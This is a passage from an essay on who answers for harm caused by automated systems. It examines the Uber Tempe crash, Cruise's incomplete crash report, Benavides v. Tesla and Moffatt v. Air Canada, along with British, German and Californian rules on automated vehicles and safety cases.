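The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the NTSB says Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. So although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, the system repeatedly predicted her path as if she had just appeared.

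The system registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and it did not brake. Uber was worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently, so it had programmed a one-second pause in which the system could check the hazard or the driver could take over. The system did not alert the driver when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. By then braking could not prevent it, so with 0.2 seconds left the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

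A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car could have stopped in time. The car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the system first classified her as a bicycle. Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared, building up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, but the car could still have stopped in about 42 metres. With 1.2 seconds left, it was about 22 metres away. The police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 *g* on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had taken full effect at once. Hard braking at that point would therefore have prevented the collision or made it much slower.

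The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its system was driving. Both companies thought the two systems' radars might interfere and that the brakes could not handle commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

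Most people found Vasquez's conduct easier to understand than the software's. According to Insurance Journal (2019), police said she had been streaming a television show until about the time of the crash, which they called "entirely avoidable". She told investigators she had been attending to the system's tablet, but it had displayed nothing that needed her input. Camera footage showed that she was looking down towards where she had put her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

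In March 2019, a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The prosecutor's office did not explain its reasons further (Jones Day, 2019). A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no civil court decided whether the company had been negligent towards her.

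### The moral crumple zone

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described what can happen to people in Vasquez's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, even if the operator had little control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it. Unlike a responsibility gap, which leaves nobody to blame, a moral crumple zone puts too much of the blame on one person.

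Vasquez fits this description only partly, because she had some control. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She must have known that this was dangerous, so it would be wrong to call her a scapegoat.

But the NTSB also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. People tend to stop watching a machine that usually works, and Uber had no adequate way to deal with this. It had removed the second employee from its test cars, which left one person to do all the watching. It could have reviewed recordings of its drivers but rarely did. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. A company that relies on a person's attention as its main protection against a fatal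 error has a duty to check whether she is paying attention.

Vasquez's fault doesn't reduce Uber's. Elish's idea therefore applies best to the criminal proceedings, in which the person in the car was convicted and the company that had designed her job was not charged. The NTSB's findings, published eight months after the prosecutor's letter, don't show that the prosecutor was wrong, because the NTSB does not assign blame and a poor safety culture is not in itself a crime. *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley, 2019) quotes the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who warns that the letter "doesn't exonerate Uber" and says he would still like the company to apologise publicly and explain what went wrong.

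The remote assistant who told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus's signals were off could end up in a similar position. Her mistake is easy to describe, while a decision about how much weight to give an assistant's answer is spread over years of design work.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Pulling over is often sensible after a collision, but the robotaxi tried to do so because it had not detected that she was underneath. It dragged her more than 20 feet, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

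Cruise had a reasonable defence for the first impact. The police thought the Nissan's driver, who fled, was most at fault, and they also cited the woman for a traffic violation. Early news stories left out the Nissan and blamed the robotaxi. Cruise's executives became preoccupied with correcting those stories, according to a report the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote for Cruise and General Motors. Cruise (2024) filed the report with a California regulator.

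At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise manager posted a message telling colleagues about the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company met officials later that day. The employees who briefed the officials planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and let it "speak for itself". Poor internet connections probably stopped officials in three of the meetings from seeing it properly, and Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging aloud.

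That afternoon, Cruise sent NHTSA a written report. The agency required the report to describe what happened before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but its second report, ten days after the crash, also left out the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. One reason it gave was that Cruise had not told it about the dragging. NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million for not fully reporting the incident, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024). In November 2024, Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 and to meet conditions for three years, including annual reports to the prosecutors,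 who can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement.

This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's January 2024 report, which concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The lawyers had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but they had not interviewed any regulators, and they were working for the companies they were investigating. They still criticized Cruise's leadership severely, so the report wasn't a whitewash. A company may also admit a charge because a trial would cost more. Even so, an admission against Cruise's interest seems better evidence of intent than the lawyers' failure to find it.

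After a crash, a company may owe the victim compensation for what its car did, and it owes the regulator an honest account. Cruise would have breached the second duty even if the dragging had been unavoidable. The car's cameras had recorded the dragging accurately, but the car could not have breached that duty because it had no obligation to report anything and no means of deciding which facts to leave out.

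Sending the video did not fulfill the company's duty either. If a regulator has to find the most important fact in one of nine camera views, the company has supplied data but has not answered for what happened.

The published agreement does not settle who at Cruise was most to blame for the omission. The charge was against the company, although a federal investigator said that the agreement also held its employees accountable. Cruise told prosecutors that the people it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. The criminal case was about the false report, so it did not determine whether the car pulled over because of a defect that Cruise should have found. The fines were for misleading the government, and the injured woman's claim for compensation was separate.

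### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he was supposed to be watching the road, but he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and crashed into an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the SUV. Tesla has said that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

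McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who also sued Tesla. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, an argument that had succeeded before. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, after hearing that the driver had been drinking. Benavides and Angulo, however, were bystanders who had never chosen to rely on the system. In their case, Judge Beth Bloom ruled before trial that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defectively designed.

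In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67% responsible. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists the damages against Tesla as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others. If the first two sums, which total $42.6 million, were 33% of the compensation, the jury valued the whole harm at about $129 million and attributed about $86 million of it to McGee.

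The jury assigned the driver twice as much of the fault as Tesla, but that division determined less than a fifth of what Tesla had to pay. Without the punitive damages, Tesla would have owed less than the $60 million for which it could have settled the case, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

After the trial, Tesla argued that references to public statements about Autopilot by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury. Autoblog reports that the jury thought the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot had helped make the driver inattentive. Juries do not publish their reasoning, so nobody can tell how much Musk's statements affected the verdict.

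Tesla's claims about Autopilot were addressed to drivers and buyers, so even if they made a great deal of difference, Tesla did not break a promise to Benavides, who may never have heard of Autopilot. The claims matter to her case because a driver who trusts a system too much endangers everyone around him, and a company that encourages this trust shares responsibility for the danger. Scanlon's principle about false expectations protects the people who hold those expectations, but a driver's false expectation can kill somebody else. A manufacturer's duty to describe its system honestly should therefore extend to people who never read the description.

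The verdict also shows that a distracted driver need not bear all the blame. Phones distracted both McGee and Vasquez from watching the road while a system was driving. The Florida jury assigned McGee most of the fault but also held the manufacturer responsible for its share. The comparison with Tempe is limited, because a civil jury needs much less proof than a criminal court and can divide fault by percentage.

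Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla was then expected to appeal to a higher court, which could reduce or overturn the award.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within six days, but Air Canada refused. Its actual policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, excluded requests made after travel.

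In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

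The idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity was the tribunal's interpretation of an argument Air Canada had not explained, though people often attribute it to the airline. Air Canada may only have meant that companies are not liable for what their representatives say, which would be a strange position but would not require the chatbot to be responsible for anything.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this. He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

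This is close to the proxy account of machine speech, on which a company can speak through its machine. However, the tribunal treated the chatbot's words as a careless statement about a policy, and did not hold that Air Canada had promised a refund. In another case, a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might escape liability for an inaccurate statement, but having taken care would not release it from a promise.

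The damages were nevertheless much the same as if the airline had made a promise. Rivers aimed to put Moffatt in the position he would have been in without the false information. Moffatt would not have taken the flights at full price, so Rivers compared the price paid with the value of the flights, using the reduced fare as that value because Air Canada offered no other evidence. Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights that would have cost 979.48 with the reduction. The airline had to pay the difference of $650.88, in effect the refund that the chatbot had described, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

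Before the hearing, Air Canada had admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said it would update the chatbot. It had also offered a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture. Correcting the chatbot would help later customers, but Moffatt wanted the airline to recognise that it owed money, which it would not have done by giving a gift.

Lawyers differ over how much the decision matters. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision offers little guidance on systems that compose answers their owners have never seen. The airline also failed to produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. The tribunal did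 not have to decide whether a company with better evidence and a clear disclaimer would avoid liability.

### Who had committed to what

The parties in these cases had taken on different commitments, and often not towards the person who was harmed.

| Case | Who had undertaken what | To whom | Who bore the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Vasquez, to watch the road | Uber | Vasquez served probation; Uber settled with the family |
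| San Francisco | Cruise, to report crashes fully, as federal rules required | NHTSA | Cruise incurred $2 million in federal fines and lost its permit |
| Key Largo | Tesla, to provide what its public claims described | Drivers and buyers | The court ordered Tesla to pay $243 million; McGee settled |
| Air Canada | Air Canada, to honour the refund rule as its chatbot stated it | Moffatt | Air Canada had to pay $812.02 |

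Only Moffatt both received an assurance and suffered a loss because of it. Nobody had promised anything to Herzberg, the woman in San Francisco or Benavides. The drivers and companies owed them the ordinary care that people on a road owe to strangers. A theory of machine promises, even if correct, could therefore leave out most of the people whom driverless cars can hurt.

No machine paid anything in any of the four cases. The people harmed needed a defendant with assets, and Air Canada's customer would not have had one if the airline's argument had succeeded.

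In Tempe and Key Largo, a person behind the wheel took much of the blame. Driverless cars remove that person, and some legislatures have given people inside an automated vehicle immunity for how it drives. This might make it harder for companies to shift blame onto an individual, though they could still blame a remote assistant or another road user. Cruise's executives focused on the Nissan's driver, with good reason when it came to the first impact.

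### What so few cases cannot establish

These cases are famous rather than representative, so nobody can use them to estimate how often a company answers for harm its system causes, or how much it usually pays. Most disputes end in a settlement, and the public may never learn what the evidence was. If Tesla had accepted the $60 million offer, there would have been no verdict on how much of the crash was its fault.

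These cases also give little indication of how the next one will be decided. A second jury could hear the evidence about McGee's crash and divide the fault differently. Cruise negotiated its agreement, and the Arizona prosecutor gave no reasoning that anyone could apply elsewhere. The United States has no federal statute on liability for self-driving cars, so courts decide fault case by case, largely under state law, according to the National Law Review. The outcome of a similar crash may depend on the state where it happens.

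Each case also involved a fairly obvious human failing. Vasquez looked at her phone and Uber didn't check on her, Cruise left out a fact it knew, McGee took his eyes off the road, and Air Canada published two inconsistent rules. So these four cases provide no evidence about whether anyone would deserve blame for a harm that involved no such failing, such as the boy's injury when a shadow fell across the stop arm.

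## What road and vehicle laws require, and of whom

The prosecutors, jury and tribunal in those four cases relied mostly on rules that predate driverless cars. Britain, Germany and California have since written rules specifically for automated driving. Duties under road law usually fall on the driver, so when nobody is driving, legislators have to assign those duties to someone else. They have nearly always chosen a company.

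### Traffic violations without a driver

In September 2025, police officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after seeing it make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. The police department said that "since there was no human driver, a ticket couldn't be issued" (Jacobs, *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*). A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that officers had to issue such tickets to a licensed person, because the violation counted against that person's driving licence.

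Since 1 July 2026, officers in California who see an automated car apparently break a traffic rule have been able to send its manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the officer to record the alleged violation, when and where it happened, and that the car was driving itself. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car was endangering people. The DMV can then demand video, sensor data and the system's steering and braking commands.

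The notice carries no fine. Under *Vehicle Code section 38752* (Public.Law), it doesn't create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may dispute that the violation happened. But the California DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that forwards a notice late, according to its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). It can do the same to a company that fails to correct a fault. The California Assembly Democratic Caucus (2024) said the notices would give the DMV data to help it decide when to adjust permits.

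Parking tickets, by contrast, don't require a driver. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) counts 4,178 in San Francisco in 2025 and 4,131 more by 19 July 2026. The fines came to nearly $1 million, or about $120 each. Waymo therefore pays more in fines when one of its cars parks badly than when one drives past a school bus's stop arm. Even a fine of $1,250, the most that a Texas driver can pay for a first offence of passing a bus, would hardly matter to Waymo, but losing its permit would end its business in California.

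A more serious weakness is that a notice need not lead to a public decision. A human driver who gets a ticket must pay it or contest it in court, and either way there is an official answer to whether she broke the law. The DMV reviews a notice and decides what the manufacturer must fix, but the regulation on notices does not require the DMV to publish its findings or even the number of notices police have issued. Parents at a school could find it hard to learn whether officers had reported the cars that drive past it.

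The DMV's order of 11 November restricted Waymo's permit by barring its vehicles from freeways. CBS News reports that, according to the DMV, the freeway incidents behind the order happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. The new rules let the DMV limit where a fleet drives without banning it altogether, so Waymo's more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles could keep driving on surface streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A manufacturer can ask for a hearing on some orders of this kind, but the order remains in force while it waits. If the DMV has suspended the permit, the manufacturer must show why the suspension should end.

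Before the cars go into service in California, the manufacturer must also certify that its system is designed to obey traffic law, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the people in the car or other road users. This is closer to ranking safety above traffic law than to making the law a hard constraint. It would allow a car to drive past a school bus's stop arm, where the road was clear, to escape a lorry with failed brakes. A company might also try to use the exception to excuse a car that passed a bus merely because its planner rated the risk as low. The word "necessary" should rule that out, but someone other than the company has to check whether passing the bus was necessary.

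Another Californian rule bars manufacturers from advertising a car in terms likely to make a reasonable person believe that it is autonomous when it isn't. This rule would have been relevant to the dispute over Tesla's Autopilot. Scanlon's principle about false expectations is similar, but it protects people who would suffer a significant loss, whereas a regulator can apply the advertising rule before anyone has relied on the claim.

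### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's duties among several parties. Each self-driving model must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which must ensure that the cars keep driving safely and legally. A person on board who is in a position to take over is the "user-in-charge". She commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and for her own driving once the car has signalled her to take over and given her time to do so. A robotaxi without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys.

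The immunity is fair, because someone the law allows to stop watching the road lacks the knowledge and control that blame requires. It would not have protected Vasquez or McGee, who were both supposed to be watching. The Act also makes it a crime for the companies to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, with heavier penalties if a death or serious injury follows. Most of this is not yet in force. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), a law firm's article from late October, says the government plans the full set of regulations for late 2027.

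Before the government authorises a car, it must be satisfied that the car can travel autonomously, safely and legally. It will judge safety partly by a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, contains a draft of the statement. The Act requires the principles to aim for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads to be safer than they would be without the cars.

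The government has proposed to set the standard at that level and no higher. When an earlier government consulted on the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one. The department's main reasons for not going higher are that nobody has defined a higher standard that a regulator could measure, and that stricter rules than other countries have would delay cars that could save lives. The second reason depends on the cars being safer than the drivers they replace. The department's evidence for this is mainly Waymo's American figures, and it concedes that other companies' cars and future British fleets may do worse.

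In British law, driving below the level of a competent and careful driver is already the offence of careless driving, so Anthony Gold's description of the standard as notably above what the law expects of human drivers is doubtful. The standard is higher than average driving but no higher than the care drivers already owe each other. The Act mainly changes who has to meet the standard and when, since a company must now satisfy the government before its cars carry anyone.

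Under the ten draft principles, self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code;
2. maintain control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably and signal their intentions clearly;
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
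8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design;
10. take account of the territory where they operate.

The sixth principle addresses the fair distribution of risk. A fleet that halved deaths among car passengers but doubled them among cyclists could reduce total deaths and still breach this principle. The draft doesn't specify how large an increase is disproportionate, so engineers designing a planner that weighs one person's risk against another's would have to guess the limit.

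The tenth requires a company that compares its cars with human drivers to use a comparison that sufficiently represents British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Waymo's published comparison with all drivers on the road would not meet this requirement.

The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early British fleets will be too small for statistically significant results, and crash figures are available only after the cars are on the road. The department relies instead on behaviour that examiners can test, and reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. But a car that behaves well in every test can still behave badly in a situation nobody tested. A software release can also change a car's behaviour after the test, as a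 Waymo release did in September 2025. The Act therefore requires the government to monitor the cars in use and publish a report each year.

The department left explainability and resistance to cyberattack out of the principles because it thought other parts of the regulations could deal with them better. It didn't state that the cars must drive without human monitoring, because the principles already imply it. It also left out passengers' safety and wellbeing, software updates, cooperation with investigations and sharing what a company learns from incidents. Conditions on the company's authorisation or the operator's licence could cover several of these. This division makes sense, since only a company, not a car, can cooperate with an investigator. But people who want answers after a crash will depend on regulations that the government has yet to finish. Anthony Gold was still describing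 the principles as a draft in October.

### Who pays in London

A separate British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself in a public place, the insurer pays the people injured. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless, though they may receive less if they were partly at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An injured cyclist can't be expected to investigate the car's planning software, and the Act leaves that to the insurer, which has the means to do it.

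The 2018 Act may not help people injured by London's first robotaxis. Since 3 September 2026, Uber customers have been able to book rides in cars that run on Wayve's software, with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel. Under the Act, a car counts as driving itself only if nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it. Anthony Gold concludes that the safety driver's duty to supervise would appear to exclude the insurer's automatic liability, although this depends on the car's operating mode and what the driver has to do, not merely on her presence. The Act also originally covered only vehicles that a minister had listed as able to drive themselves safely, so an unlisted model would have fallen outside it anyway.

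If the Act doesn't apply, the cyclist has to show that the safety driver was negligent or the car was defective, and she may have to argue both at once. The company added the safety driver to make the car safer, but her presence makes the cyclist's claim harder to win. The safety driver is also in much the same position as Vasquez was, and could take the blame for faults in a system she didn't design. Parliament could remove this anomaly by extending the insurer's liability to supervised trials.

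### Germany's ban on weighing people

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry issued 20 rules for automated driving. The rules put human life above animals and property, and they prohibit distinguishing between people by personal features, such as age, sex or physical condition, when an accident is unavoidable. The commission rejected offsetting one victim against another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

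The German parliament made part of this binding in 2021, when it amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Such a vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid all harm, it must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

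A manufacturer may build cars that recognise children. A planner may slow down more for a small child because she is more likely to run into the road, since this relies on a prediction about her movements and endangers nobody else. The ban applies when the planner chooses whom to endanger. A manufacturer could comply by giving the component that makes this choice each person's position, speed and likely path, but not their age or sex. Engineers could then run every simulated emergency twice, once with a child and once with an adult making the same movements. If the car's choice changed, that would indicate a forbidden weighting, or at least something that behaves like one.

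This is harder with a learned planner, which may pick up an unintended preference from its training data. A system trained on people's responses to the Moral Machine would almost certainly break the law, because respondents preferred to spare the young.

The ban may also lead to more deaths. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die from the same impact, so a planner that minimised expected deaths would take age into account. German law seems to rule this out, even though the aim is to save lives and not to rank them. Supporters can reply that nobody should become a preferred target because she is likely to survive. The statute doesn't cover how many people are at risk on each side, so a manufacturer still has to decide whether its car should swerve towards one person to avoid five.

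German law also assigns duties to people outside the car. The vehicle's keeper, who would be the operator of a robotaxi fleet, must maintain it and is generally liable for injuries it causes, even when the keeper is not at fault. The keeper must also ensure that a human "technical supervisor" is available remotely. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre for the supervisor to approve. The car must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. This would help protect against a wrong answer like the one in Austin, but only if the car detects the danger the supervisor has missed.

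### Safety cases

Regulators increasingly ask companies for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts from a claim, breaks this down into narrower claims, and gives evidence for each. For example, a company might claim that its cars will pass a school bus illegally no more than once in 100,000 encounters. Its argument could be that this will hold as long as:

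- the cars detect school buses and their stop arms;
- the planner keeps a car still until one of the events in the statute ends the duty;
- a remote assistant's mistake can't send a car past the bus;
- no software update undoes any of this.

Evidence for the first claim might come from recorded drives, and evidence for the second from simulation or a proof. A reviewer could then look for the claim with the weakest support. Waymo's September 2025 release would have contradicted the last claim, and the assistant's wrong answer in January 2026 would have contradicted the third. A safety case is broader than a guarantee because the company has to argue that its assumptions hold, not just state them.

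California now requires every application to put automated cars into public service to include a description of a safety case. It must cover functional safety, which concerns what happens when a part fails. It must also cover the safety of the intended function, which concerns harm that occurs even though every part works as designed, for example because a shadow hides a stop arm from a working camera. The other required topics are artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. The DMV can choose whether to ask outside experts to review the case.

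Critics worry that companies will in effect assess their own safety. In 2025, the British government asked for evidence on how it should use the safety principles, and the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises the 80 responses. Of the 53 respondents who gave a view on using the principles before cars go on the road, 45% agreed with the government's approach and 23% disagreed. Some opponents said that it relied too heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases, and compared it unfavourably with the regulation of medicines. But drug companies also run many of their own trials, so the important difference is how closely the regulator examines the results. A company making a safety case has to give reasons that others can challenge before anyone is hurt. This is a form of answerability only if someone competent does challenge them.

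A United Nations regulation on automated driving systems would also require a safety case, along with a company system for managing safety and monitoring of the cars in use. The driving system would have to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The Department for Transport wrote in June 2026 that the regulation, if adopted, should come into force in early 2027. Countries that apply such regulations recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer could use much of the same evidence in many markets. The United States doesn't belong to that arrangement.

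American manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal agency has to approve a driving system before it goes on the road. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a Republican congressman introduced in February 2026, would require manufacturers to submit safety cases. It passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 and was pending before the full committee in the spring, according to the National Law Review. It would override conflicting state bans on manufacturing but create no new liability rules, and a company that complied could still face a lawsuit.

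For now, the main federal duty arises after something goes wrong, when a manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must report and remedy it. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that Waymo filed two recalls soon after California's freeway ban. One concerned the closed lanes. The other, filed after a collision involving an officer directing traffic, concerned cars that didn't follow manual directions from emergency responders. Waymo called both recalls voluntary, which is accurate insofar as no regulator had ordered them, but a company that knows of a safety defect is still required to report it.

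### Whether the machine owes anything

Each of these rules corresponds to a demand that people might make on moral grounds.

| Law | Moral demand | Who owes the legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2024 Act | Drive as carefully as a good driver would | Authorised self-driving entity |
| Britain, 2018 Act | Compensate the people the car injures | Insurer |
| Germany, 2021 statute | Do not value one person's life above another's | Manufacturer |
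| California, notices | Answer for breaking traffic rules | Manufacturer |
| California, advertising | Do not mislead people about what a car can do | Manufacturer and its agents |
| United States, recalls | Repair dangerous faults | Manufacturer |

None of these laws places a legal duty on the machine itself. Texas comes closest by treating an engaged driving system as the vehicle's operator, but it sends the citation to the company. The British draft similarly sets out what "self-driving vehicles should" do, but a sentence at the end makes the regulated company responsible for compliance. In both places, the car's behaviour determines whether there has been a breach, and the company is responsible for it.

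Legislators could have imposed duties on the car itself, since the law has long imposed duties on companies, which are also artificial persons. But every sanction in these laws depends on something that a company has and a car lacks, such as a permit, money or managers who fear a criminal conviction. Proposals to give AI systems legal personhood would have to supply a substitute, and none of these laws provides one.

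The laws also differ from morality over who may demand performance. Most of these duties are owed to a public authority, which is the "creditor" in Singh's terms. A manufacturer in California owes its report to the DMV, and a British company will have to satisfy a minister. The injured cyclist can herself claim compensation, under the 2018 Act or the ordinary law of negligence. But a boy who jumps clear of a car that has passed his bus has no injury to claim for, and none of these rules entitles his parents to an explanation from the company. If Kiener is right that those who endanger others owe them an answer, the company still has a moral duty to give the parents one.

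Conversely, the British insurer must pay even if everyone involved was careful. So whether a company has a legal duty doesn't show whether it has treated someone badly.

The law can still change what people owe each other. Britain has no general rule that traffic must stop for a school bus, and the Highway Code tells drivers to pass one slowly and carefully because children may be getting on or off. A driverless car that slowly passed a stopped school bus in Leicester could be within the law, but in Austin it would break the law if the bus's stop arm was out. Children in Leicester are just as easily hurt, and the company owes them just as much care. But a child in Austin may step into the road because she has learned that cars stop when the arm comes out. She expects this because Texas law requires it, so a company operating there has a moral reason to stop its cars that it would not have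 in Leicester.
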